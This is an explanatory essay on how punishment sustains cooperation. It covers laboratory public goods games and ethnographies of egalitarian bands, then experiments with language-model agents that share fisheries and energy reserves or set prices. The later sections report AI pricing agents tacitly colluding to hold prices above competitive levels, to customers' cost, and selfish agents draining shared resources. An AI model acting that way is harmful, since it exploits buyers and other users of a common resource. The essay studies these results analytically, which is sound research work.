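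Revenge was difficult in Zurich because players saw only the total punishment they had received, not who had sent it. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, let players see who had punished them and respond. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. This made cooperators reluctant to punish, and cooperation broke down. The groups earned less than groups that could not punish, where free-riding was also common.

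The cost of punishing someone therefore includes the risk of retaliation. If each token spent removes 3 from the target, cancelling a free-rider's gain costs 4 tokens. If the free-rider has an even chance of retaliating with 4 tokens, which would remove 12 from the punisher, the expected cost rises from 4 to 10. A punisher acting alone would then expect to lose more in the first round than the 8 tokens a round they could gain from the free-rider's reform.

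### Whether punishment pays

In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had pairs of students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a third option, punishment, in which a player gave up one unit to make the other lose four. After each round there was a three-quarters chance of another. The option made cooperation more frequent but did not raise average earnings. The players who earned most seldom punished and answered defection with defection instead, while those who earned least tended to punish.

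Some of this correlation would appear even if punishing did not harm the punisher, because a player matched with a persistent defector earns little and has more reason to punish. The comparison of average earnings does not have this bias, and average earnings did not improve either.

Short games leave groups little time to recover the cost of punishment. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) addressed this by comparing public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. Groups that could punish earned less than groups that could not over 10 rounds, but more over 50, because contributions stayed high and members rarely had to punish anyone. Fehr and Gächter had already seen the start of this pattern in ten-round games. In groups that kept the same members, the option to punish lowered earnings at first but raised them from the fourth round on, while in groups whose members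 changed every round it raised them only in the last two rounds.

The two results are compatible, but they concern different games as well as different lengths of time. In a pair, a player can punish a defector without a fine by defecting in return. In a larger group, this would also hurt those who cooperated. A targeted fine helps most when there are several people to protect and enough rounds left for them to benefit from the defector's change in behavior.

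### Unequal power to punish

In most punishment experiments, everyone has the same power to punish. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) reports a public goods game in which some members' punishment tokens destroyed more of the target's earnings than others' did. It compares these groups with groups whose members had equal punishment power, controlling for the average effectiveness of punishment.

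The unequal groups contributed about as much as the equal ones, and their overall earnings were similar. Strong players punished more than weak players and ended with higher earnings, but contributed about as much as weak players did. The folk theorem allows an arrangement among patient players in which the strong keep their own tokens while making the others contribute, but on average the strong players didn't try this.

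It is less clear why. Strong players may have feared punishment by the weak, or they may have thought equal contributions were fair. If it was fear, a lot depends on how much damage the weak could still do. Nikiforakis and Normann had varied the damage punishment did in an earlier experiment with equal players, *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (2008). The more damage each token of punishment did, the more people contributed. Below a certain level of effectiveness, punishment could not stop the usual decline in contributions and left the group poorer.

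O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt (2009) tested a more extreme inequality in *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games*. In some groups only one member could punish, so nobody could punish that member. Contributions rose to the same level as in groups where everyone could punish, and profits were larger. Having a single punisher avoids the problem of deciding who should pay to punish, and the waste of several people punishing the same offender. The result is encouraging about leaders who are willing to enforce a norm, but it is no assurance that cooperation would last if a leader whom nobody could punish broke the norm.

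Experiments with pairs of players gave a result less favourable to punishment. Bone, Wallace, Bshary and Raihani (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, matched strong players with weak ones in a repeated game. They wanted to know whether punishment had failed in earlier two-player experiments because the players were equals, which made it easy for the target to retaliate, and whether a strong punisher might do better.

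Players who had defected were most likely to switch to cooperation when their partner had cooperated. If the partner also punished them, they were no more likely to switch, and in some circumstances they were more likely to keep defecting and to retaliate. So punishment by strong players did not make weak players more cooperative. Cooperation in this first experiment was all or nothing, and the same four researchers suspected that players needed a way to respond by degrees. Their follow-up, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), let players choose how much to invest, but punishment by strong players still did not increase cooperation.

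These experiments contradict the prediction that cooperation collapses once some people are stronger than others. But the stronger players in them mostly had more power to hurt others, which does not necessarily make a player harder to hurt. In the public goods game, punishing a free-rider who is harder to hurt takes more tokens. Suppose one player free-rides, the other three have 24 tokens each, and every token they spend on punishment removes r tokens from the free-rider. Cancelling the free-rider's gain of 12 costs each of the three 4/r tokens. When r is 3, each is left with about 22.7. When r is 1, each is left with 20, which is what everyone would have if nobody contributed. When r is below 1, the three lose more by enforcing cooperation for a round than by giving up on it.

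The strong players also had no outside option that would have weakened the threat of sanctions. Their earnings depended on the same pot or partner as everyone else's. An experimenter had given them their advantage, and it lasted about an hour.

### Small bands and would-be dominators

Anthropologists have described how groups deal with members whose strength is real and lasting. Christopher Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that small societies without chiefs are egalitarian because some members would like to dominate and the rest join forces to stop them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate it. The group starts with criticism and ridicule. If that fails, its members may ignore the person's orders, move away, expel the person or, in rare cases, kill them.

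Richard Lee recorded an extreme case in *The Dobe !Kung* (1984), about hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari. A man named /Twi had killed three people when the community ambushed him. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died the women and men stabbed his body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility. Attacking a practised killer alone would have been dangerous, and acting as a group spread the risk. It also left his relatives with no one person to blame, which addresses the problem of retaliation that broke down cooperation in Nikiforakis's laboratory experiment. Boehm describes another solution, in which a group leaves the killing to a close relative of the offender so that no other family starts a feud.

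Such accounts show that a coalition can overcome a large difference in individual strength, but not how often it succeeds, because Boehm drew his evidence from societies that were still egalitarian when ethnographers visited them. A society where a strong man and his allies had won would no longer have qualified. The coalitions also relied on people's physical vulnerability, since everyone sleeps and a weak person with a poisoned arrow can kill a strong one.

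The band usually did not need violence. Colin Turnbull lived with Mbuti net-hunters in the Ituri forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and described in *The Forest People* (1961) how they dealt with a man named Cephu. When the Mbuti hunt, some stretch their nets in a long arc while others drive animals towards them. Cephu secretly set his net in front of the rest, so the first animals to flee ran into it.

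The others found out. When he came into camp that evening, nobody offered him a seat, and people laughed at him and told him that animals lie on the ground. Cephu said he was an important man, the chief of his own band, and a senior hunter replied that he could take his band and hunt somewhere else. Cephu had only four or five families with him, too few for a net hunt. He apologised and gave up his meat, and the others searched his huts and took what was there, even from the cooking pots. Later that night he joined the others in singing.

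The case had almost everything that deterrence requires. The other hunters saw the offence and knew who had committed it, and they lost nothing by punishing him, since they went home with more meat. The punishment worked because Cephu had no good alternative to staying in the group. If he had had twenty families behind him, he could have accepted the invitation to leave.

### Whether people punish one another outside the laboratory

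Cephu's punishment was very different from a fine in a public goods experiment, where one person gives up money to reduce another's. The philosopher Francesco Guala based an objection on this difference in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012). He accepted that people in experiments give up money to punish others, but denied that this showed how people sustain cooperation elsewhere, because he found hardly any field evidence of individuals making a substantial sacrifice to punish free-riders on their own. In the ethnographic accounts he reviewed, people mostly gossip about, mock and avoid offenders, which requires little sacrifice. When a group does something harsher, its members usually act together or give the task to someone with recognised authority.

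Ostrom's field research supports much of this. Users of forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that have lasted a long time tend to appoint monitors who answer to them, and penalties start very low and grow only for repeat offenders. Farmers who run their own irrigation systems in Nepal meet every year, make their own rules, create monitoring jobs and punish rule-breakers. Their systems generally deliver more water to the farmers at the far end than government systems do. The users have set up these arrangements so that nobody has to punish alone or give up much to do it.

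One reply to Guala is that punishment would be rare if the threat of it worked. In the 50-round experiments, people seldom punished in the later rounds, yet contributions stayed high. Rare punishment in the field therefore does not rule out an effective threat. But this reply does not show that the threat in the field is of individual, costly punishment rather than gossip or exclusion.

*Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) also provides some direct evidence, from 88 cattle raids by the Turkana, herders in East Africa who have no central government. Several hundred men might join a raid, many of them strangers to each other. Some deserted or hung back, and their communities punished them with fines and beatings. The punishment was severe and reached beyond small bands of relatives, but the community imposed it together, so the case is stronger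 evidence against the view that serious sanctions need a state than against Guala.

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis came closer to the laboratory situation with *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012). They had actors break rules in front of passengers at the main underground station in Athens, by littering or by standing on the walking side of the escalator. Some passengers rebuked these strangers, whom they were unlikely to meet again, but most did not. In a survey, people commonly said they would keep quiet because they feared how the offender might react.

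## Experiments in which AI agents share a limited resource

In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people overused a common pool until they could discuss it or fine one another. Researchers have since put AI agents in similar situations, mostly without any means of punishment. The agents may exhaust the resource because each takes what is best for itself, or because they misjudge how fast the stock will shrink, get a sum wrong or follow a confusing prompt. All of these look like a tragedy of the commons, but only the first is a conflict between individual and collective rationality, because the others could lead an agent to ruin a resource it had all to itself.

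### Five fishers and a lake

The best-known of these tests is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, each running on its own copy of the same language model, fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Every month each agent chooses a catch without knowing what the others will choose. The simulation then reveals each agent's catch, and the agents discuss the result. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the lake's limit. The run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, in which case the lake cannot recover and the fishing ends.

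Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. Over a year this gives them 600 tons, or 120 each. If each takes 15 tons instead of 10, only 25 tons remain. These double to 50, which is not enough for a second catch of the same size. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

A selfish agent can sometimes catch more by holding back than by overfishing. If the other four agents keep to 10 tons each, the fifth can also take 10, or it can take all 60 that are left and end the fishing. Taking 60 tons at once equals six months of taking 10, so the agent does better by holding back if it expects the fishing to last longer than six months. The discount-factor condition gives the same threshold, since (60 − 10)/(60 − 0) is 0.83, the weight a patient agent would give next month's catch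 relative to this month's if it expected six months of fishing on average. But if the agent expects the others to empty the lake, it gains nothing by holding back. A group of selfish, patient agents could therefore either preserve the lake or empty it, depending on what each expects of the others.

GovSim mainly measures survival time, which is the number of months the stock stays above the collapse level, and survival rate, which is the share of runs that last the full 12 months. It also measures the total catch, how equally the agents share it, and how often an agent takes more than the sustainable amount.

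In experiments from 2024, only the most powerful models managed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Communication was very important to the successes, as it was in Ostrom's experiments with people.

One test of whether poor foresight caused the earlier failures adds a sentence to the prompt when an agent is choosing its catch. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) describes this sentence, which gives a number of tons and warns that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than that. Piatti and colleagues found that groups with this hint sustained the resource significantly better. The hint supplies the arithmetic without changing the agent's goal, so poor foresight probably explains part of the earlier failures. However, the hint also prompts the agent to consider what would happen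 if everyone did the same, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the arithmetic. This is a familiar form of moral reasoning, and the researchers call the method universalization.

Newer models can still overfish the lake until it collapses. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-4o and four newer models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemma-4-31B. When the researchers prompted every agent to care only about its own catch, and the group had no formal agreement, the lake lasted 6.2 months on average, with a margin of error of about three months. This result is not directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the researchers told these agents to be selfish.

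### What selfish agents should have done

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, calculated how selfish agents would use a shared resource and compared this with what language models did. Four copies of the same model play households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. After using its own supply, each household is 2.75 kilowatt-hours short each night, which makes 11 for the four. It can request this energy from a shared reserve, switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours of flexible demand, or buy expensive power from the grid.

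The reserve starts half full, with 30 of its 60 kilowatt-hours. In each round it regains rS(1 − S/K), where r is the regeneration rate, S is the amount it holds and K is its capacity. The inflow is largest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty. Heavy use also gradually reduces the capacity. The prompt tells each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasts and warns that drawing the reserve down heavily can lower its future capacity for everyone, but it does not tell the agents to preserve the reserve. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's past requests, and they do not know that the run will last 24 rounds.

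The researchers changed only the regeneration rate, so that the maximum inflow was above, equal to or below the 11 kilowatt-hours that the households lacked. Each model played ten runs in each condition. The table gives the average shortfall of the reserve below its most productive level, as a share of that level:

| | Inflow up to 13.75 | Up to 11 | Up to 10 | Up to 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
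| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated selfish use, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Calculated selfish use, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner's optimum, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the scarcest condition, the reserve was practically empty by the end of a night in 29 of 30 runs. The four households lacked 11 kilowatt-hours in total and the reserve could regain 9.17, so to avoid emptying it, each initially had to switch off only about 0.46 of its 3 flexible kilowatt-hours. Once the reserve was empty, each household was short of the full 2.75 kilowatt-hours.

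The planner in the table chooses one policy for all four households to maximise their combined benefit. The rows on selfish use come from "open access", in which each household maximises its own benefit given what the others do. At a discount factor of 0.95, even selfish households preserve the reserve, because each expects to need it later. At 0.90 they drain it about as much as Grok-4.3 did. These calculations are approximate and cover only policies that use the same fractions in every round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone did not cause the depletion. They add that limited planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each have caused it.

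A discount factor of 0.90 could, however, reflect uncertainty about when the run would end rather than short-sightedness. The prompt did not give the length of the run, and a perfectly patient agent would use this discount factor if it thought each round had a one in ten chance of being the last. Selfish agents that expected about ten rounds could therefore have drained the reserve rationally.

Two results make this explanation less convincing. In a version with faster regeneration and higher demand, the models' shortfalls were between 0.63 and 0.72, while the calculated selfish shortfall at 0.90 was 0.19. The same expectation about the length of the run can't explain both versions. When the researchers had Gemini reason for longer in the scarcest condition, its shortfall fell from 0.455 to 0.102, so much of its overuse seems to have come from reasoning too briefly. Longer reasoning did not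 significantly change the other two models' shortfalls, so the cause of their overuse is less clear.

### Larger groups and imitation

Querying a language model for every decision becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Their prompts asked for either a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one, using words such as "self-interested". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, for a total of 9,216. Groups of up to 256 of these programs then played for 20 rounds.

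In the commons game, each agent in a group of n takes either 1/(2n) or 1/n of the stock each round. If everyone takes the smaller share, half the stock remains and grows back completely, but if everyone takes the larger share, nothing remains. When one agent takes the larger share, a full stock recovers to only 84 per cent by the start of the next round in a group of four, but to 99 per cent in a group of 64. The agent doubles its take in both cases, but in the larger group the damage barely affects it. The other agents can't identify it because their programs receive only the number of agents that held back in the previous round.

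The researchers then simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude. After a few games, each user compared results with another user picked at random. The better the other had done, the more likely the user was to copy the other's choices. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent (the lowest possible group total) to 100 per cent (the highest). In the threshold game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes.

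| | Collective attitude, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold game | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Commons game | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that the collective attitude did better in small groups because more of them consisted entirely of collective agents by chance. These all-collective groups earned enough to attract imitators, even if collective agents lost out in mixed groups. A group of 64 is very unlikely to be all-collective. The result depends partly on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, though larger groups remained riskier at the other settings the researchers tried. The simulated users also have no product loyalty or switching costs, which probably makes selfish agents spread more easily than they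 would in a real market.

This is a clearer case of self-interest than the energy reserve experiment. The researchers set the attitudes, and selfish strategies spread because users who chose them tended to earn more. The conflict is partly between users, since each does better by choosing an agent that harms the others.

Agents that aimed at the group's benefit rather than their own sometimes failed to achieve it. In the commons game, groups of 64 agents that all used Gemini's collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare, while Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well. Across all the possible histories of a short game, Gemini's agents held back 33 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude's and 67 per cent for GPT's. In the threshold game, groups with a large majority of collective agents had the opposite problem, because too many agents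 contributed even though contributions above the threshold brought no further benefit.

### When contracts leave something out

Rules might prevent such losses even among selfish agents. Christoffersen and colleagues show that binding contracts can do this in theory. Huang and colleagues examine what happens when no contract can cover everything that matters.

Suppose two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require both to contribute, but nobody can verify how hard either of them works. The following payoffs come from the formula that Huang and colleagues use for their experiments, with convenient numbers:

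| | Other works hard | Other slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Works hard** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **Slacks** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

The total is highest, at 20, when both agents work, but this is not an equilibrium because either agent can get 12 instead of 10 by slacking. A fine can't prevent this if the contract's enforcer can't tell working from slacking. In the best equilibrium, one agent works and the other slacks, for a total of 19. If both slack, each hoping the other will work, the total falls to 12.

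The theorem generalises this example to a set of possible situations, some of which must be covered by the same contract terms because no terms can distinguish them. Let W* be the highest total payoff possible in a situation, and W(M) the highest total in any equilibrium among selfish agents under a contract or other mechanism M. Suppose that, under every available mechanism, there is a positive probability of a situation in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. Then the expected value of W* − W(M) is positive for every M. This expected loss is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest amount by which a suboptimal outcome can fall short of the best.

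The theorem rests largely on the assumption that the best outcome is not an equilibrium in some situations, since selfish agents must then lose something in them. Huang and colleagues prove that this assumption holds in two cases familiar from the theory of punishment: when the available evidence looks the same whether an agent cooperated or defected, and when the gain from defecting is larger than the biggest penalty the mechanism can impose. They accept that the theorem does not apply when contracts are complete, or when payments can be unlimited and depend on the right outcome. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties can sometimes get round events they cannot describe by writing contracts in terms of payoffs, but this requires them to commit not to renegotiate, which other economists have disputed.

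The theorem also doesn't show that the loss is large. In the software example, the unavoidable loss is 1 out of 20, although agents that fail to coordinate can lose much more.

Prosocial agents can avoid even this loss. In the paper's model, such an agent maximises its own payoff plus the group's total weighted by λ. If the other agent works hard, an agent that stops slacking loses 2 itself but raises the total by 1, so it will work hard if λ is above 2. Both agents then get 10. The agent has to know which action is best for the group, but nobody has to verify its effort. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, each agent is also better off when all are prosocial than when all are selfish. This does not hold in every game, and Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 result that altruism can make congestion worse when agents share routes.

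### Testing contracts and prosocial prompts

The researchers first tested this in one-off games, such as two companies deciding whether to enforce safeguards on their AI services. In one version each player also chose a level of effort that no contract could mention. The agents had no contract, a written agreement that nobody would enforce, or an agreement that a program enforced. The prompt told them to be selfish, told them to be prosocial, or gave no such instruction. This table shows how often the five models reached the best outcome, on average, in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort:

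| | Selfish prompt | No instruction | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Written agreement, not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Agreement enforced by a program | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Enforcement left selfish agents well short of the best outcome, as the theorem predicts. The percentages exaggerate their losses, because an outcome just below the best counts as a failure, just as a disastrous one does. Selfish agents under enforced agreements got 63 per cent of the payoff that prosocial agents got without any contract.

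Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the choices that models made with neither a contract nor an instruction, and their estimates were close to zero for all models except GPT-4o. They conclude that most of the models they tested would need explicit prosocial instructions to close the gap. The results in the middle column are more encouraging, because the same models nearly always reached the best outcome once they had a written agreement, even one that nobody would enforce. But a sample prompt for these games also told the model to honour its commitment, so the models may have been following instructions.

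The researchers then used GovSim's lake again, with between zero and five prosocial agents. The selfish prompt told an agent that it wanted only to maximise its own catch, and the prosocial prompt told it to maximise the group's. Agents could propose rules and adopt them by majority vote. In some runs the rules were only a written agreement, while in others a separate model turned them into a program that could limit catches. Other versions of GovSim add fines or expulsion.

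Across all these conditions, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones made the lake last 4.2 months longer and increased the total catch by about 120 tons, a fifth of the 600 tons possible with steady regrowth. Written agreements added only about 30 tons. Rules enforced by a program did not increase the catch, and with steady regrowth they reduced it by about 28 tons.

The enforced rules failed partly because the agents wrote bad rules, a problem the theorem does not cover. With steady regrowth, a limit of 10 tons each would have worked, but many groups set limits far below that. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each fisher 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. A group of Grok agents fixed every catch at 6 tons when the lake held 70 tons, which made sense for that month but would waste fish once the stock had recovered. Agents renegotiated in only 12 per cent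 of the rounds in which their rule was inefficient.

The comparison between selfish and prosocial groups is the strongest evidence in these studies that agents' objectives affect whether a shared resource survives. Both groups used the same models and fished in the same lake, so a general weakness in arithmetic cannot explain the difference. However, the prompts' wording may confound the comparison. Both prompts gave an example in which one agent catches 10 fish and the others catch 40, but only the prosocial prompt added these up to 50, which happens to be the sustainable catch in tons.

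Another part of the prompt could have hurt both groups. Its example correctly stated that 60 tons remain if the agents catch 30 out of 90, but calculated this as 30 × 2 instead of 90 − 30. The prompt also guaranteed only the first two months of fishing. Since emptying the lake yields as much fish as six months of restraint, a selfish agent that expected the fishing to end soon had a good reason to empty it. The experiment therefore shows that changing the objective changes the outcome, but it doesn't show that selfish agents would destroy a lake they expected to use for years.

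A smaller test also suggests that motive matters. The researchers gave selfish Grok-4.1-Fast agents a fixed limit of 3 tons each and changed only whether the prompt described it as enforced. Agents broke the limit in 51 per cent of their decisions when told it was enforced and in 85 per cent when told it was not. If they had broken it only because they could not do the sums, this change should have made no difference. But the test covered only one model, and 3 tons is much less than the lake could supply, so many violations may have done no harm.

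### From a simulated lake to deployed agents

Whether deployed agents would behave this way depends first on who controls them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments such as the public internet, where nobody is in charge. GovSim's fishing scenario is closest to the open environment, because no outside authority can impose a quota on the fishers. A company whose agents share a computing budget can cap what each may use, so the fishing scenario is a better guide to how agents of different companies might behave towards each other. However, most of these experiments used copies of a single model, and a mixed group could behave differently.

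The effects of overuse also depend on the resource. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants using the same online service, which slows down for everyone when demand is too high. This is a social dilemma, but the service may recover as soon as demand falls, whereas a lake that loses all its fish cannot. Deployed agents may also know less about the resource than simulated agents, whose prompts state how much is left and how it renews itself. An agent that doesn't know it is sharing a resource can deplete it even if it is neither selfish nor bad at arithmetic.

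Simulations are better at identifying causes than at predicting how often agents will deplete real resources. Researchers can change only the objective or only the regeneration rate, which is rarely possible in a real system. They can also detect damage that would not show up in any single decision. In the scarcest version of the energy experiment, households needed at least 93 per cent of their expensive grid power in the second half of the run, after many requests that had each looked reasonable. Because the damage is delayed, poor foresight is plausibly a problem outside the laboratory too. Reid and colleagues list long-horizon planning among the areas where current agents struggle most, because nothing shows whether a plan is the best one and early errors compound with every later step.

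## Experiments in which AI agents set prices

Agents that keep prices high harm their customers, whereas overfishing a lake harms the agents themselves. The threat of punishment from other sellers can sustain the high prices.

### What buyers lose to a cartel

Suppose buyers will buy 100 − p units of a product at price p, and each unit costs 20 to make. If sellers keep undercutting each other, the price falls to 20 and buyers buy 80 units. They would have paid between 20 and 100 for each of these units, so they gain 40 a unit on average, or 3,200 in total, which economists call the buyers' surplus. A cartel makes the most profit at a price of 60, where it sells 40 units and earns 40 on each.

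| Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (competition) | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 60 (cartel) | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |

Compared with competition, the cartel costs buyers 2,400 and brings sellers 1,600. The difference of 800 comes from the 40 units that are no longer sold, each worth on average 20 more to a buyer than it cost to make. A cartel can do a lot of harm at prices below 60. At a price of 40, sellers already earn three quarters of the maximum profit, and buyers lose 1,400.

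Two sellers who share the cartel's profit earn 800 each. If one of them charges 59, it wins every customer and earns 1,599, but only until the other cuts its price to cost, after which neither earns anything. The threshold discount factor under grim trigger is therefore almost exactly 0.5. With n sellers it is about 1 − 1/n, or 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. The threat of a price war has the same role as the fine in a public goods game, except that customers are better off when it fails to deter undercutting.

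### Programs that learn by trial and error

Simple software can learn to keep prices high in this way. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. The program keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, p) for charging price p in situation s, where the situation is the set of prices that all sellers charged in the last round. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

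Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, δ is the discount factor, s′ is the new situation and α sets how fast the program learns. The last term is the value of the best price in the new situation, so a price that earns well now but provokes a price war gradually gets a low value. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time.

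Calvano and colleagues found that these programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. The programs also learned to punish price cuts without being programmed to do so. If one cut its price, they all charged low prices for a limited period and then gradually returned to the high price. Theorists recommend this kind of temporary punishment over grim trigger. High prices also appeared with different numbers of sellers and when costs or demand differed between them.

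The method is slow, however. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, trained similar programs and considered the training finished only when each program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take more than 270 years to complete that many rounds.

### Language models and the fear of price wars

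Language models need no such training, because they can start setting prices from written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether they would also reach high prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a study that Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes in detail and partly repeats. They used the same market as Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, so the dearer one keeps some of its customers. Each unit costs 1 to make, and seller 1 sells

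q₁ = 100 e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round both sellers charge 1.47, which is the competitive price here. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.93. If one seller charges 1.93, the other earns most by cutting to about 1.66. The threshold discount factor for holding the monopoly price is therefore about 0.39, so it takes little patience.

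In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. The agents did not know the demand formula. They saw up to 100 rounds of past prices along with their own sales and profits, and each could leave notes for its next round. The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit and tested two endings to this instruction, with 21 runs of each. In one, they warned agents against "actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged agents to try risky or aggressive prices and reminded them that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They did not mention collusion or retaliation in either version.

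Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level in many of its runs.

Fish and colleagues then looked for signs that a fear of punishment kept prices up. Agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war, especially with the first version of the instruction. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers restarted finished runs from an earlier round, after replacing an agent's notes with text that expressed concern about a price war. The agent then chose a significantly higher price than it had originally. Since nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the concern raises prices.

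There is less evidence that the agents would have carried out the threat. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the first version, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent. If the first agent kept its price down, the estimates imply that the other would eventually lower its price by about 2 cents in total. A response this weak would hardly make undercutting unprofitable. The agents might have responded more strongly to larger cuts, but the estimates come from ordinary price movements and can't show this.

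Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found the same difference between the two versions, though prices were lower overall. With the first version, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the second, only 29 per cent ended above the competitive price. These agents reacted more strongly to each other's prices with the second version, where prices were lower. If retaliation were the main support for high prices, one would expect stronger reactions with the first version, although a quick reaction to a rival's price can also be ordinary competition.

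### Differences in patience and information

Two copies of one model with identical instructions are an easy case for collusion. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ in the two respects that matter most in the theory of punishment: how much they value the future and what they can see. They used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters in ten runs per condition, and checked the main results with GPT-5-mini in five. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts, and impatient ones had a discount factor of 0. Percentages are relative to the competitive price of 1.47:

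| Sellers | Average price, DeepSeek | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Both patient, but one cannot see the other's past prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| Both impatient | 1.47 (about 0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |

The DeepSeek results move in the direction that theory predicts, since in theory impatience and poor information both weaken the threat of a price war. In one run of the third condition, the agent that could see both prices noticed that the other agent always charged 1.60, and settled on 1.55 to take some of that agent's customers.

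But in the second condition, theory predicts that both sellers' prices should fall all the way to 1.47, because no threat can make a seller with a discount factor of 0 keep a price that loses it money today. Prices stayed 10 per cent above that level. The threat of punishment can't explain this gap. More likely, the impatient agent hadn't worked out its most profitable price, since it didn't know the demand formula.

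The GPT-5-mini results fit less well with the idea that collusion is fragile. Differences between the sellers lowered the price, but only from 2.31, far above the monopoly price, to 2.00, slightly above it. At 2.31, so many customers stop buying that each seller earns only about 24 per round, compared with 22 under competition and 34 at the monopoly price. At 2.00 each earns about 33, so the mismatched pair came closer to the result a cartel would choose. GPT-5-mini also charged far too little when both agents were impatient, which suggests that it exaggerated whatever its instructions emphasised.

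Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek sellers. They compared every average price with 1.47, although this is the competitive price for two sellers, and competition among more sellers would push it lower. The last column corrects for this, using the competitive price that the same demand formula gives for each number of sellers:

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Above that price |
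|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
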